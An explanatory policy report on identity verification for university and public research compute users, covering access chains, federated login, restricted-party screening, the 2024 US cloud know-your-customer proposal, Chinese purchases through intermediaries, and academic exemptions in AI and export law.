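# Identity verification for university, academic and public research compute users

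## Who uses academic computing and what an identity check establishes

Universities and public research programs give students, staff, visitors and outside collaborators access to powerful computers for work such as climate modeling, protein simulation, class exercises and training AI systems. Governments pay for some of these computers, mostly supercomputers at universities and research centers. Universities rent others by the hour from cloud companies such as Amazon. In both cases, the organization that owns the computer may know a user only as someone with an account from a certain university.

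Identity verification for academic computing concerns three separate facts about a user: who they are, where they work or study, and whether a law or a program's rules bar them from the machine. Policymakers could exempt academic users from these checks, let their institutions vouch for them, or apply the same checks that a cloud company's commercial customers face. How much each option would achieve depends on which intermediaries give the user access to the computer and what each one knows.

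### From the owner of the computer to the user

Access to cloud computing usually passes from the cloud company to a university, then to the head of a laboratory or the teacher of a course, and then to the user. The June 2026 customer agreement of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment for an account. The customer is responsible for whatever its end users do and must suspend any end user it learns has broken the terms.

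Eighty institutions subscribe to a shared AWS contract from Internet2, a networking consortium of US universities. According to Internet2's *Amazon Web Services (AWS)*, they can choose a single institutional bill or direct billing to account holders. An institution that chooses the single bill is one paying customer to Amazon, however many of its people log in.

In some university cloud arrangements, the university can match a login to a person, but the cloud company can often identify only the university unless it asks. A professor who fills in the University of Oregon's *Cloud Account Request* gives the email addresses of an owner, who is responsible for the account, and a budget approver, who is responsible for the charges. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, people reach AWS with their campus login, which creates no native user account within Amazon, according to the university's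 *AWS* help page. The University of California, Santa Barbara accepts only its own identities on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and its *Identity & Access Management* guide gives outside collaborators a separate route.

Access to public supercomputers also involves a program that shares out time on them. In the United States that program is ACCESS, funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency. According to Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023), in *ACCESS*, the program grants a project an allocation, often in credits, which the project exchanges for time on particular machines. The centers that run the machines, called resource providers, set the exchange rates. ACCESS allocation policies require a project leader to be a US-based researcher or educator, at graduate-student level or higher. The leader can then add undergraduates, colleagues and collaborators abroad.

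The project leader is the first to know who the users are. ACCESS knows once they have ACCESS accounts on the project, and the resource provider knows once it opens accounts for them on its machine. NSF asked for names only recently. According to ACCESS's *2026-02-24* (2026), the minutes of the program's executive council, NSF wanted project leaders to submit the names and affiliations of all international users, and wanted a list of those users every six months. ACCESS counts users as international if their home institution is outside the United States, whatever their citizenship.

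The chain has gaps, partly because resource providers also give out computing time at their own discretion, and ACCESS may have no record of the people who use it. In the minutes of the council's next meeting, ACCESS's *2026-03-03* (2026), John Towns of the program's coordination office warned of "unknown user records", and Nathan Tolbert of the allocations team said that ACCESS had no way to stop a center from adding people. Other services run all their users' jobs through one community account, so even the center may see only the service's name.

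### Four checks and what gets past each

Identity proofing establishes that the applicant for an account is a particular real person. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides it into steps. The checker works out which single individual the applicant claims to be, confirms that the evidence (such as a passport) is genuine and its details accurate, and confirms that the applicant is its true owner. Banks do this under customer identification programs, their written procedures for identifying and verifying customers. But even when every step succeeds, proofing does not establish who employs the person, so a student with a genuine passport can pass and still work for a barred institute.

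Authentication comes later, at each login. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as a claimant proving possession and control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a security key. A successful login is good evidence that the account's holder has returned but little evidence that they still belong to the university, since someone who left in June can still log in that September if nobody closed the account.

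Affiliation is a person's current tie to an institution, as a student, employee or visitor. The usual evidence is an email address. ACCESS requires one that matches the user's stated institution. TACC, the supercomputing center of the University of Texas at Austin, has required the same since January 6, 2026, and the institution must also be one it has approved. A genuine address can still mislead. At the ACCESS council's March 2026 meeting, Tom Furlani, who leads the program's metrics team, asked how ACCESS would classify a visiting researcher who has a University of Illinois account but is really an international user. Towns added that many international people have long-lasting Illinois addresses. Bruno Abreu of the allocations team replied, according to ACCESS, that this was an identified risk.

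Screening compares a person or an institution with government lists of restricted parties. If nobody has verified the applicant's identity, the applicant can give an invented name, which will match nothing. Institutions are also hard to match because they go by translations, abbreviations and former names. At the February meeting, ACCESS staff described manual checks against a government list. ACCESS noted that Tolbert doubted how accurately they could match institution names from one list to another.

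### How a university login reaches an outside service

A research service can get most of its information about a user's affiliation through federated login, in which the user signs in with a home university account. For example, a chemistry student could use her university account to sign in to a research computing system outside her university if the system accepts logins through CILogon, which connects campus accounts to such systems.

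She first picks her university from a list. CILogon takes the list from the records of InCommon, a US federation of universities and other organizations, which also imports foreign institutions through eduGAIN, an international arrangement. CILogon supports more than 5,000 identity providers. Being listed means only that an institution has registered a login system. It does not give anyone permission to use a particular computer, though Congress would cite such a list in the 2026 dispute over Chinese institutions. If her university is missing, she can log in with a free account from Google, GitHub, Microsoft or ORCID, a registry of researchers.

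Her browser then takes her to the university's login page, where she enters her campus username and password. The university authenticates her, so the outside system needs no password of its own. This is much of the appeal, and InCommon advertises one login for thousands of research tools.

Next, the university sends CILogon an assertion, a message that confirms her login and includes some details about her. The federation publishes cryptographic keys for both sides so that each can trust the other's messages. CILogon takes her name, email address and a unique identifier from the assertion and passes them to the research system in a standard format. The university may also include her status, such as "student" or "member", and sometimes a grade for how well it verified her identity.

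CILogon guarantees the research system only an identifier for the user and the name of the service that issued it. Everything else depends on the university, and many universities send different details for different people. Some withhold them for visiting researchers, or for students who have opted out under FERPA, the US student privacy law. When a detail is missing, CILogon suggests that the system ask the user to type it in, but the university has not vouched for what the user enters. CILogon also warns against using email addresses to tell people apart, because an institution may give a former user's address to someone new.

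The information can also be out of date. CILogon never erases a detail from its database on its own, and it overwrites one only when the university sends a new, non-empty value. If a university stops sending a status for a former student, the last one stays in the database. The details that CILogon describes also don't include citizenship or a second employer, the facts a screener would most want about a visitor.

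### What a restricted-party list is

Restricted-party lists name organizations and people with whom US law or policy bars or limits certain dealings. The one that comes up most often in this field is the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It covers foreign companies, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, November 2025 version), an exporter needs a license before sending specified goods, software or technology to a listed party. Other dealings stay legal, though BIS regards any transaction with a listed party as a "red flag" that calls for extra care.

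The Entity List includes universities. In the copy on the University of Georgia's *Export Control* page, the entry for Beihang University in Beijing covers all items subject to the export regulations. According to BIS, a listed university's employees fall under the same license requirement as the university, but its students do not, because they don't owe it the kind of duty that employees do. Current enrollment or past employment there is still a red flag. An American supplier may sell ordinary goods to a listed university's employee who is visiting the United States, but letting that employee see controlled source code or technology may count as a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to the person's own country.

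Several departments keep their own lists. OFAC's *Other Non-Treasury Sanctions and Trade Related Resources*, a page from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, refers readers to the Consolidated Screening List, which merges export screening lists from the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury. Searching that list is the obvious first step, but it is not enough for ACCESS, which told users in a notice of October 1, 2025 that they must not be "associated with" parties on several lists, including two from the Department of Defense (ACCESS, 2025). The wording also seems to cover more people than the export rule does. A student at a listed university is outside the BIS license requirement, yet it is hard to see how that student is not associated with the university.

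### Three policies and an invented university

An academic exemption would free compute providers from verifying the identity of academic users. The export rules would still apply, even if no one has checked who the user is.

In delegated verification, the university or the project leader checks users' identities, and the provider relies on the result. The university starts with an advantage because it admitted the students, hired the staff and issued the logins.

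"The same checks as commercial customers" can mean that the provider checks the university as its customer, or that it checks every person who uses the university's account. The first is closer to equal treatment under present terms, because a company with 3,000 engineers on one AWS account is also a single customer, answerable for its own end users. Checking every university user but not those engineers would treat universities more strictly than businesses.

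A hypothetical US university shows how much the policies differ. It has one cloud contract with a single bill and 3,000 users, including 900 foreign nationals and 120 visitors from other institutions. Some of the visitors are also foreign nationals.

| Policy | The cloud company checks | The university checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nobody | Nobody |
| Delegated verification, all users | No users | 3,000 users |
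| Delegated verification, foreign nationals only | No users | 900 users |
| Same checks, university as customer | The university | Nobody |
| Same checks, every user | The university and 3,000 users | Nobody |

The counts include only checks that the policy itself requires. The university will have done some checking already, in admissions and hiring.

Checking only the 900 people in the third row saves less work than it appears to, because the university needs a reliable record of citizenship for all 3,000 to find them. It would also miss some restricted people, since the Entity List contains no US persons but, as BIS points out, other government lists do. Under ACCESS's definition of an international user, the number would fall to 120 at most. That count would exclude a Brazilian doctoral student enrolled at the university and include an American visitor employed by a university in Brazil.

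Suppose one of the 120 visitors works for a university on the Entity List, is spending a year in a campus laboratory, and has a valid campus login. Under an exemption, nobody has to check the visitor. If the cloud company checks only its customer, it screens the name of an American university and finds nothing. If it checks all 3,000 users by passport, it confirms that the visitor is a real person, but screening the visitor's name probably also finds nothing, because the list names the employer. The company would have to ask where the visitor works, and then either accept the answer or ask the university.

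Delegated verification can catch this visitor only if someone at the university recorded the visitor's home employer and compared it with the lists. The host professor almost certainly knows where the visitor came from, but the office that issues campus logins may have only a name, an end date and the word "visitor".

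## The US proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed to make cloud companies identify their customers much as banks do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required each company to run a customer identification program, verify its foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large AI model on its machines. Commerce appears never to have finished the rule, but the text is detailed enough to show what "the same checks as commercial customers" could mean for universities. The proposal has no provision for universities, students or research, so their treatment depends on its general definitions.

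In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks because foreign attackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order added AI. It called for reports on foreign training runs and for identity checks by foreign companies that resell American cloud services. Neither order was meant to keep listed universities from getting computing power, and the resulting rule is poorly suited to doing so.

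### Who is a provider, a customer and a foreigner

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It also covered free and trial services. A provider was any US person that offered such a service, including a US reseller but not an American company's foreign subsidiary.

The proposal defined a customer as whoever contracts with the provider to create or maintain an account, so a university that holds the contract would be the customer. Cloud companies would also have had to identify a customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who own at least 25 percent of it or exercise "substantial control" over it. No individual owns 25 percent of a public university. Its president might count as having substantial control, but a student or an ordinary professor would not. Commerce asked for comments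 on how to define "substantial control".

The most important part of the proposal for campuses is its definition of a US person, which covered citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law and "any person located in the United States". All 900 foreign nationals at the invented university in the previous section would be US persons while on campus, and so would the visitor employed by a university on the Entity List. The deemed-export rule instead depends on a person's nationality, even when that person is on an American campus.

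Relying on location also disadvantages people who leave the United States. A Brazilian student who opens an account from São Paulo during the summer is a foreign customer, while an American who opens one at the next desk is not. Commerce did not explain what should happen to an account that the student opened in Ohio and later used from Brazil, apart from a general duty to recheck customers' information periodically.

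### What the company would collect and verify

The company would have collected each foreign customer's full legal name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, along with the IP addresses used for access and the places from which the customer would use the service. An organization would also have given the jurisdiction where it was formed and the names of its beneficial owners. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome.

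The proposal is less clear about what companies would have to collect from Americans. In the proposal's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a minimum set of data that companies would collect from every prospective customer. The text of the regulation sets that minimum only for foreign customers, but it requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person. On either reading, companies would have to ask every customer for some information, because otherwise they could not tell who is foreign.

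The company would then have had to verify each foreign customer's identity before opening an account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. Each company could design its own procedure to suit its risks. Commerce asked whether it should refer companies to NIST's identity guidelines, but did not propose to require them. Each company would also have needed rules for when to refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer it could not verify. It would have had to keep its records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

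Each year the company would have had to certify its program to Commerce and report its number of customers, its foreign resellers, and any foreign customers it could not verify. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violators risked up to 20 years in prison.

The proposed regulation includes almost no screening of customers. Commerce assumed in its cost estimate that companies would compare customers with government lists of known malicious cyber actors, but the regulation does not include this step or mention the Entity List. The Secretary of Commerce could have prohibited accounts for particular foreign persons or countries, but only after finding a connection to malicious cyber activity. A foreign university on a restricted-party list could therefore have given its real name and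 passed every check.

### Reports on foreign AI training

Cloud companies would also have had to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" within 15 days of knowing, or having reason to know, that it could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of computations, the start and end dates, the hardware and the security measures protecting the finished model.

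The Commerce Department set no size threshold and promised to publish the technical conditions later. It started from the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

A Chinese doctoral student who trained such a model for her thesis in Ohio would not have triggered a report, because she would have counted as a US person while there. A visitor who trained one for his employer in Beijing might have triggered a report, since he would have been acting on behalf of a foreign person. But the duty to report depended on what the cloud company knew, and the company would probably have seen only an American university's account.

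### Four academic customers

The table applies the definitions to four kinds of academic customer, with the professor split by location.

| Customer | Status under the proposal | Whom the cloud company verifies |
|---|---|---|
| US university with foreign students | US person | Nobody, once it has established that the university is American |
| Foreign university | Foreign customer | The university and anyone with substantial control |
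| Professor in the US with free research credits | US person | Nobody, once it has established where the professor is |
| Professor abroad with free research credits | Foreign customer | The professor, but not the members of the laboratory |
| US university that resells to its departments | US person, possibly also a provider | Nobody, once it has established that the university is American |

The entries for professors assume that the professors contract directly with the cloud company. If a public credit program holds the contract and passes the credits on, the program may be the customer instead.

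The proposal is hardest to apply to a university that resells cloud services. It defined a reseller as someone whose account exists to offer the service onward to a third party, but it did not define "third party". A university that charges its physics department for a share of the Amazon bill is most naturally seen as one organization dividing up a cost, though the definition of an "entity" included a "subgroup", so a cautious lawyer might worry that the department counts as a third party. Selling capacity to a startup, a hospital or another university looks much more like resale. The university would then be a provider itself and would need a written identification program and annual certifications. A provider that was "only a reseller" could have adopted the cloud company's program by agreement, but a university that also ran its own supercomputer might not have qualified.

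### Universities that run their own clouds

A US university fits the definition of a provider if its machines let people install and run software of their choice. It is less clear whether its users are customers, because the proposal defined an account as a "formal business relationship". An outside firm that buys time clearly has such a relationship, while a chemist with a login at her own university hardly does. A collaborator in Brazil with a free account on a public American supercomputer falls between the two, since she accepts terms of use and receives something of value.

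Commerce does not seem to have thought about these cases. Its Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 organizations. The lower figure covered a core group of cloud companies, and the upper one added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country. Universities with their own clusters are in neither group, although Commerce declined to exclude small providers as a class.

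If the proposed rule covered public supercomputers, centers would have had to verify collaborators abroad but almost no one in the United States. ACCESS classifies users differently. It counts a Tsinghua University employee who spends a year in Illinois as an international user, whereas Commerce would have counted that employee as a US person.

### The exemption for deterring abuse

Commerce proposed one exemption from the identification program. The Secretary could grant it to a provider with an approved Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a written plan for detecting and stopping malicious use. The provider would list warning signs suited to its accounts, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, and watch for them. It could respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. The provider's board or a senior manager would approve the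 plan.

The Secretary would have consulted the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence before granting an exemption. The provider would have had to send a notice every year to keep the exemption, and the Secretary could have revoked it at any time. Exempt providers would still have had to report foreign AI training.

Membership in a consortium would have counted in a provider's favor. Members would have pooled data using techniques that hide individual customers, so that one company could learn about patterns of abuse at another without reading its customer records. The consortium would also have shared tools and expertise with smaller providers. Universities already run shared arrangements such as InCommon, and they could plausibly create a joint deterrence program too.

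A university could have applied for the exemption as a provider, but probably not as a customer. The Secretary could exempt any "specific type of Account or lessee", which is broad enough to cover university accounts as a class. But the application procedure was written for providers, so a company such as Amazon would have had to apply on behalf of its university customers. The Secretary also had to find that good security practices were in place, so academic status alone would not have been enough.

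For many universities, the exemption would have been more trouble than the checks. Commerce estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and keep the record, so a center with 300 collaborators abroad could have checked them all in about 100 hours. The exemption would also have replaced identity checks with monitoring for hacking, which would not detect an employee of a barred institute running ordinary fluid-dynamics code.

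Commenters had already split over exemptions in 2021, when Commerce asked for views before drafting the rule and received 21 comments. Many hoped that following best practices would spare companies the cost of compliance, while others thought any exemption would defeat the rule's purpose. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, foreign or not, though most expected the requirements to be a burden. Some warned that the power to ban accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers. Commerce's summary of the comments includes none about universities or research.

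Some commenters also argued that the rule would be ineffective because malicious actors know how to avoid identity checks. A buyer can do so without a forged passport by asking another company to open the account.

### What Chinese universities bought through intermediaries

In August 2024 the news agency Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents that had appeared on public Chinese databases over the previous year. At least 11 state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, which carried the report. Four of them named AWS, and they reached it through Chinese intermediaries. The companion piece, Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*, includes six universities and colleges. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and tokens are the pieces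 of text by which AI companies bill for the use of a model.)

| Buyer | What it sought | Price | Intermediary | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS account with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips | 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) | Yunda Technology | Amazon |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 yuan | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | Amazon |
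| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Azure | Not reported | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Microsoft |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not reported | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | Unknown |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 yuan | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | Unknown |
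| Tsinghua University | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 yuan | Beijing Parallel Technology | Unknown |

Tender documents are good evidence of what a buyer wanted and, where they record an award, of who supplied it, but they don't establish what the buyer eventually ran. Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute, announced it would spend 184,000 yuan on AWS but later told Reuters it had not gone ahead. An Amazon spokesperson disputed the Fujian case, saying that most of the tender was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips.

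None of this broke American law. The United States banned exports of both chips to China but did not ban renting them out. The US government added USTC to the Entity List in May 2024, a month after the record of USTC's contract with the Hefei center.

Commerce's proposal would probably have put Shenzhen University's name on record. If Yunda opened the account to pass it on, it was a foreign reseller, and Amazon could have kept it as one only if Yunda ran its own identification program and verified the university. If Yunda arranged an account in the university's name, Amazon would have verified the university directly. The same applies to the Fujian college. A dishonest intermediary could still have claimed to be the final user, and it would have passed a check of its business documents because it is a real company.

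Identifying the customers would not have stopped either sale, because the proposal did not bar Chinese universities from renting the chips. A report on AI training would also have been unlikely. At the price Southern University paid, Shenzhen University's 200,000 yuan would have rented one eight-chip server for about four months, a tiny amount of computing compared with what it takes to train a large model.

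The rule probably would not have covered Sichuan University's purchase, because tokens buy answers from a finished model and do not let the customer run its own software. Whether it would have covered the last three purchases in the table depends on who owned the servers. If the Hefei center owned its 4,000 chips, no American provider took part and the rule would not have applied to anyone. The rule would therefore have worked best on two small purchases and might have missed the largest.

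### What happened to the rule

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There has been no sign since then of a final version or a formal withdrawal. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a different draft rule, which would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

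The proposal's training reports and duties of foreign resellers lost their legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The basic identity checks rest on the 2021 order and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president has extended to April 1, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could probably still finish that part of the proposal.

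US policymakers have meanwhile shifted their attention from hackers to Chinese use of American chips. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would therefore depend on the companies noticing the misuse.

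Commerce itself acted in November 2026, by controlling chip transfers instead of the rental of computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement that took effect on November 19. It covers anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there also count. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step.

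"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 4,992 units, so the threshold is about 2,400 of those chips. The USTC institute's 4,000 chips would exceed the threshold on their own, at almost 20 million units. Tsinghua's 80 chips would be about 3 percent of the threshold. Small customers still matter because the threshold appears to apply to the total computing power that a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides to such companies.

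An operator has to know which organization is behind an account and where that organization's ultimate parent is based, but it could meet this test without knowing who the individual users are. The wording refers to "companies", which leaves some doubt about whether public universities are covered. American campuses are probably unaffected for now. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as arrangements involving data centers in third countries.

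The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, could affect campuses more directly. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS does not currently treat providing cloud services as an export, and the bill would let it require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins say this authority would cover remote access to controlled items "in the United States", where American universities keep their supercomputers.

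The bill would not itself require any identity check. The scope of the power would depend on the final definitions, and IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Unless it passes, an American university is not exporting anything merely by letting a collaborator in Shanghai use its supercomputer remotely, although the software or technical data it shares with that person may still need a license.

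## Exemptions for universities and small-scale research in AI and export rules

Commerce's 2024 proposal had no provision for universities, but other AI and export rules do exempt academic work. Some exempt a type of institution, some a research purpose, and some any use below a certain amount of computing. The United States has no general duty to identify cloud customers in force, so none of these exemptions waives one. They are still the best guide to what an academic exemption from identity checks might look like and how it could go wrong.

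### Colleges under New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The original text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one such model and spent over $100 million on computing for them. Accredited colleges and universities in any state did not count as large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research.

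Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original frontier AI law in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law narrows the university exemption to accredited colleges and universities in New York, again only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026). It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities, without limiting that exemption to research. The exemptions take effect on January 1, 2027.

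New York's original RAISE Act would have exempted a Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model for use in New York, but the amended act does not. The change affects few universities, if any, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold many research universities exceed. California's comparable law, SB 53, uses the same two thresholds and has no academic exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

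The words "to the extent" make the exemption depend on a college's activities as well as its status as a college. A college that sold access to its model would probably lose the exemption for that work. A regulator can manage this test for one large model. A cloud company with thousands of campus accounts would have to decide which jobs were academic research, and it usually can't see what its customers are running.

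Empire AI's exemption avoids that problem but is harder to defend. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter against the original bill, asked why lawmakers would exempt any models if they thought models were inherently dangerous. The signatories supported Empire AI and opposed the bill as a whole, but their question is fair to ask of any exemption that depends only on who owns the computer.

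### Research purpose in European AI law

The EU AI Act exempts research regardless of who does it. *Article 2* excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research, testing and development on any AI system before that system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers amended other parts of the article in 2026 but left both exclusions unchanged.

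A drug company's laboratory can therefore qualify as easily as a university's. A university that puts its model on the market loses the exclusion for work before release. A recital of the EU AI Act adds that other AI systems remain covered even when researchers use them, so a commercial chatbot is still covered when a historian uses it to analyze letters.

Both exclusions lift duties the act places on people who build, supply or use AI. They don't address who may have an account on a supercomputer.

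### Why the fundamental research rule does not decide who gets an account

American universities more often rely on an exclusion in export law that companies can also use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2025), the export regulations do not apply to technology or software that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

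The fundamental research exclusion in US export rules covers the results of research. Under a note to the rule, it does not cover controlled technology or software released to researchers so that they can do the work. Suppose an American aerodynamics group hosts a visitor from a university on the Entity List. The group can publish its paper and the visitor can read it, but if the group gives the visitor controlled simulation code, the exclusion does not apply and the transfer may be a deemed export. The rule does not address whether the visitor may have an account on the university's cluster.

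Research offices advise that the fundamental research exclusion has limits. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a page from a US national laboratory, says the exclusion applies "to technical data only". The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that the exclusion does not cover controlled equipment or collaborations with prohibited parties.

The exclusion would also be a poor basis for exempting accounts because it depends on whether the group intends to publish and whether a sponsor has imposed restrictions. The project leader knows these facts, but the computer center rarely does. They can also change. If the group later decides to keep its results proprietary, the results can fall under the export rules again, and a center that checked only when it opened the account would miss the change.

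Stricter access rules can put the exclusion at risk. Berkeley Lab says that, to qualify, a project must not have accepted limits on team members' citizenship. The regulation is less strict about federally funded work, whose results can still qualify once the researchers have met the government's specific controls and are free to publish. Still, a university that kept foreign nationals off a project to be safe might weaken its claim to the exclusion. Recording their identities would not restrict participation or publication.

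### Exemptions below a certain amount of computing

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. One exception let a single owner receive chips without a license, up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (the measure of chip power from the previous section) per calendar year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

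The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the limit at the equivalent of roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. The White House expected universities, medical institutions and research organizations to place many of the orders within it. But buyers did not have to be academic, so nobody had to decide what counted as research.

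Small buyers still had to identify themselves. Prohibited end users and organizations based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo could not use the exception, and it did not cover sales through distributors. The buyer had to certify that it would stay under the limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the government within 30 days.

The rule also contained a threshold for cloud customers. Buyers in 18 allied countries could receive chips under a separate exception if they promised, among other things, to get permission before providing organizations located or based outside those countries and the United States with enough cloud computing to train an unpublished model above 10²⁶ operations. To keep this promise, a Dutch university would have needed to know where its very largest users were based, but it would not have needed to check anyone else.

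Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and has not enforced it since. But as of mid-2026 it had not formally removed the rule from the regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the non-enforcement and concluded in May 2026 (*B-337935*) that the announcement was itself a rule under the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) considered the Diffusion Rule still legally in effect.

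The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required operators of very large computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer using enough computing to train a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Operators would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train such a model. The California State Assembly's analysis described the duties as "know your customer" requirements, including the ability to shut down the computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

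SB 1047 did not mention universities in its definition of a cluster, but it placed the duties on a "person", which included companies, individuals and "any other nongovernmental organization". The bill would therefore have covered a sufficiently large cluster at Stanford but arguably not one at the University of California, which is public, even though the risk from its users would be the same.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the most detailed threshold scheme. It would require cloud companies to verify customers who use as much computing as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out how many operations a customer had run from its bill, without looking at its code or data. The companies would monitor customers who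 reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

Egan and Heim propose that compute providers verify an organization, its owners and its senior managers. If a university were the customer, the provider would learn the names of its board members but not the name of the doctoral student running the job. The scheme would exempt small users and also leave most individual users at a large academic customer unidentified.

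### Converting 10²⁶ operations into GPU-hours

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs do not reach that peak, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 40 percent of it:

- Operations per GPU-hour: 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.42 × 10¹⁸
- GPU-hours for 10²⁶ operations: 10²⁶ ÷ (1.42 × 10¹⁸) = about 70 million

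At full speed, the total would be about 28 million GPU-hours. At any price above roughly $1.43 per GPU-hour, 70 million GPU-hours would also cost more than the $100 million threshold in SB 1047.

The table compares this with some academic quantities. Academic allocations vary widely, but the project in the first row has 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run ten GPUs for six weeks. Isambard-AI is a British public machine at the University of Bristol, and JUPITER, in Germany, was Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in 2025. Both machines use chips from the same generation as the H100.

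| Computing | GPU-hours | Share of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One project with 10,000 GPU-hours | 10,000 | 0.014% |
| 1,700 GPUs for a year (the Diffusion Rule's limit) | 15 million | 21% |
| All of Isambard-AI (5,448 GPUs) for a year | 48 million | 68% |
| All of JUPITER (about 24,000 GPUs) for a year | 210 million | 300% |

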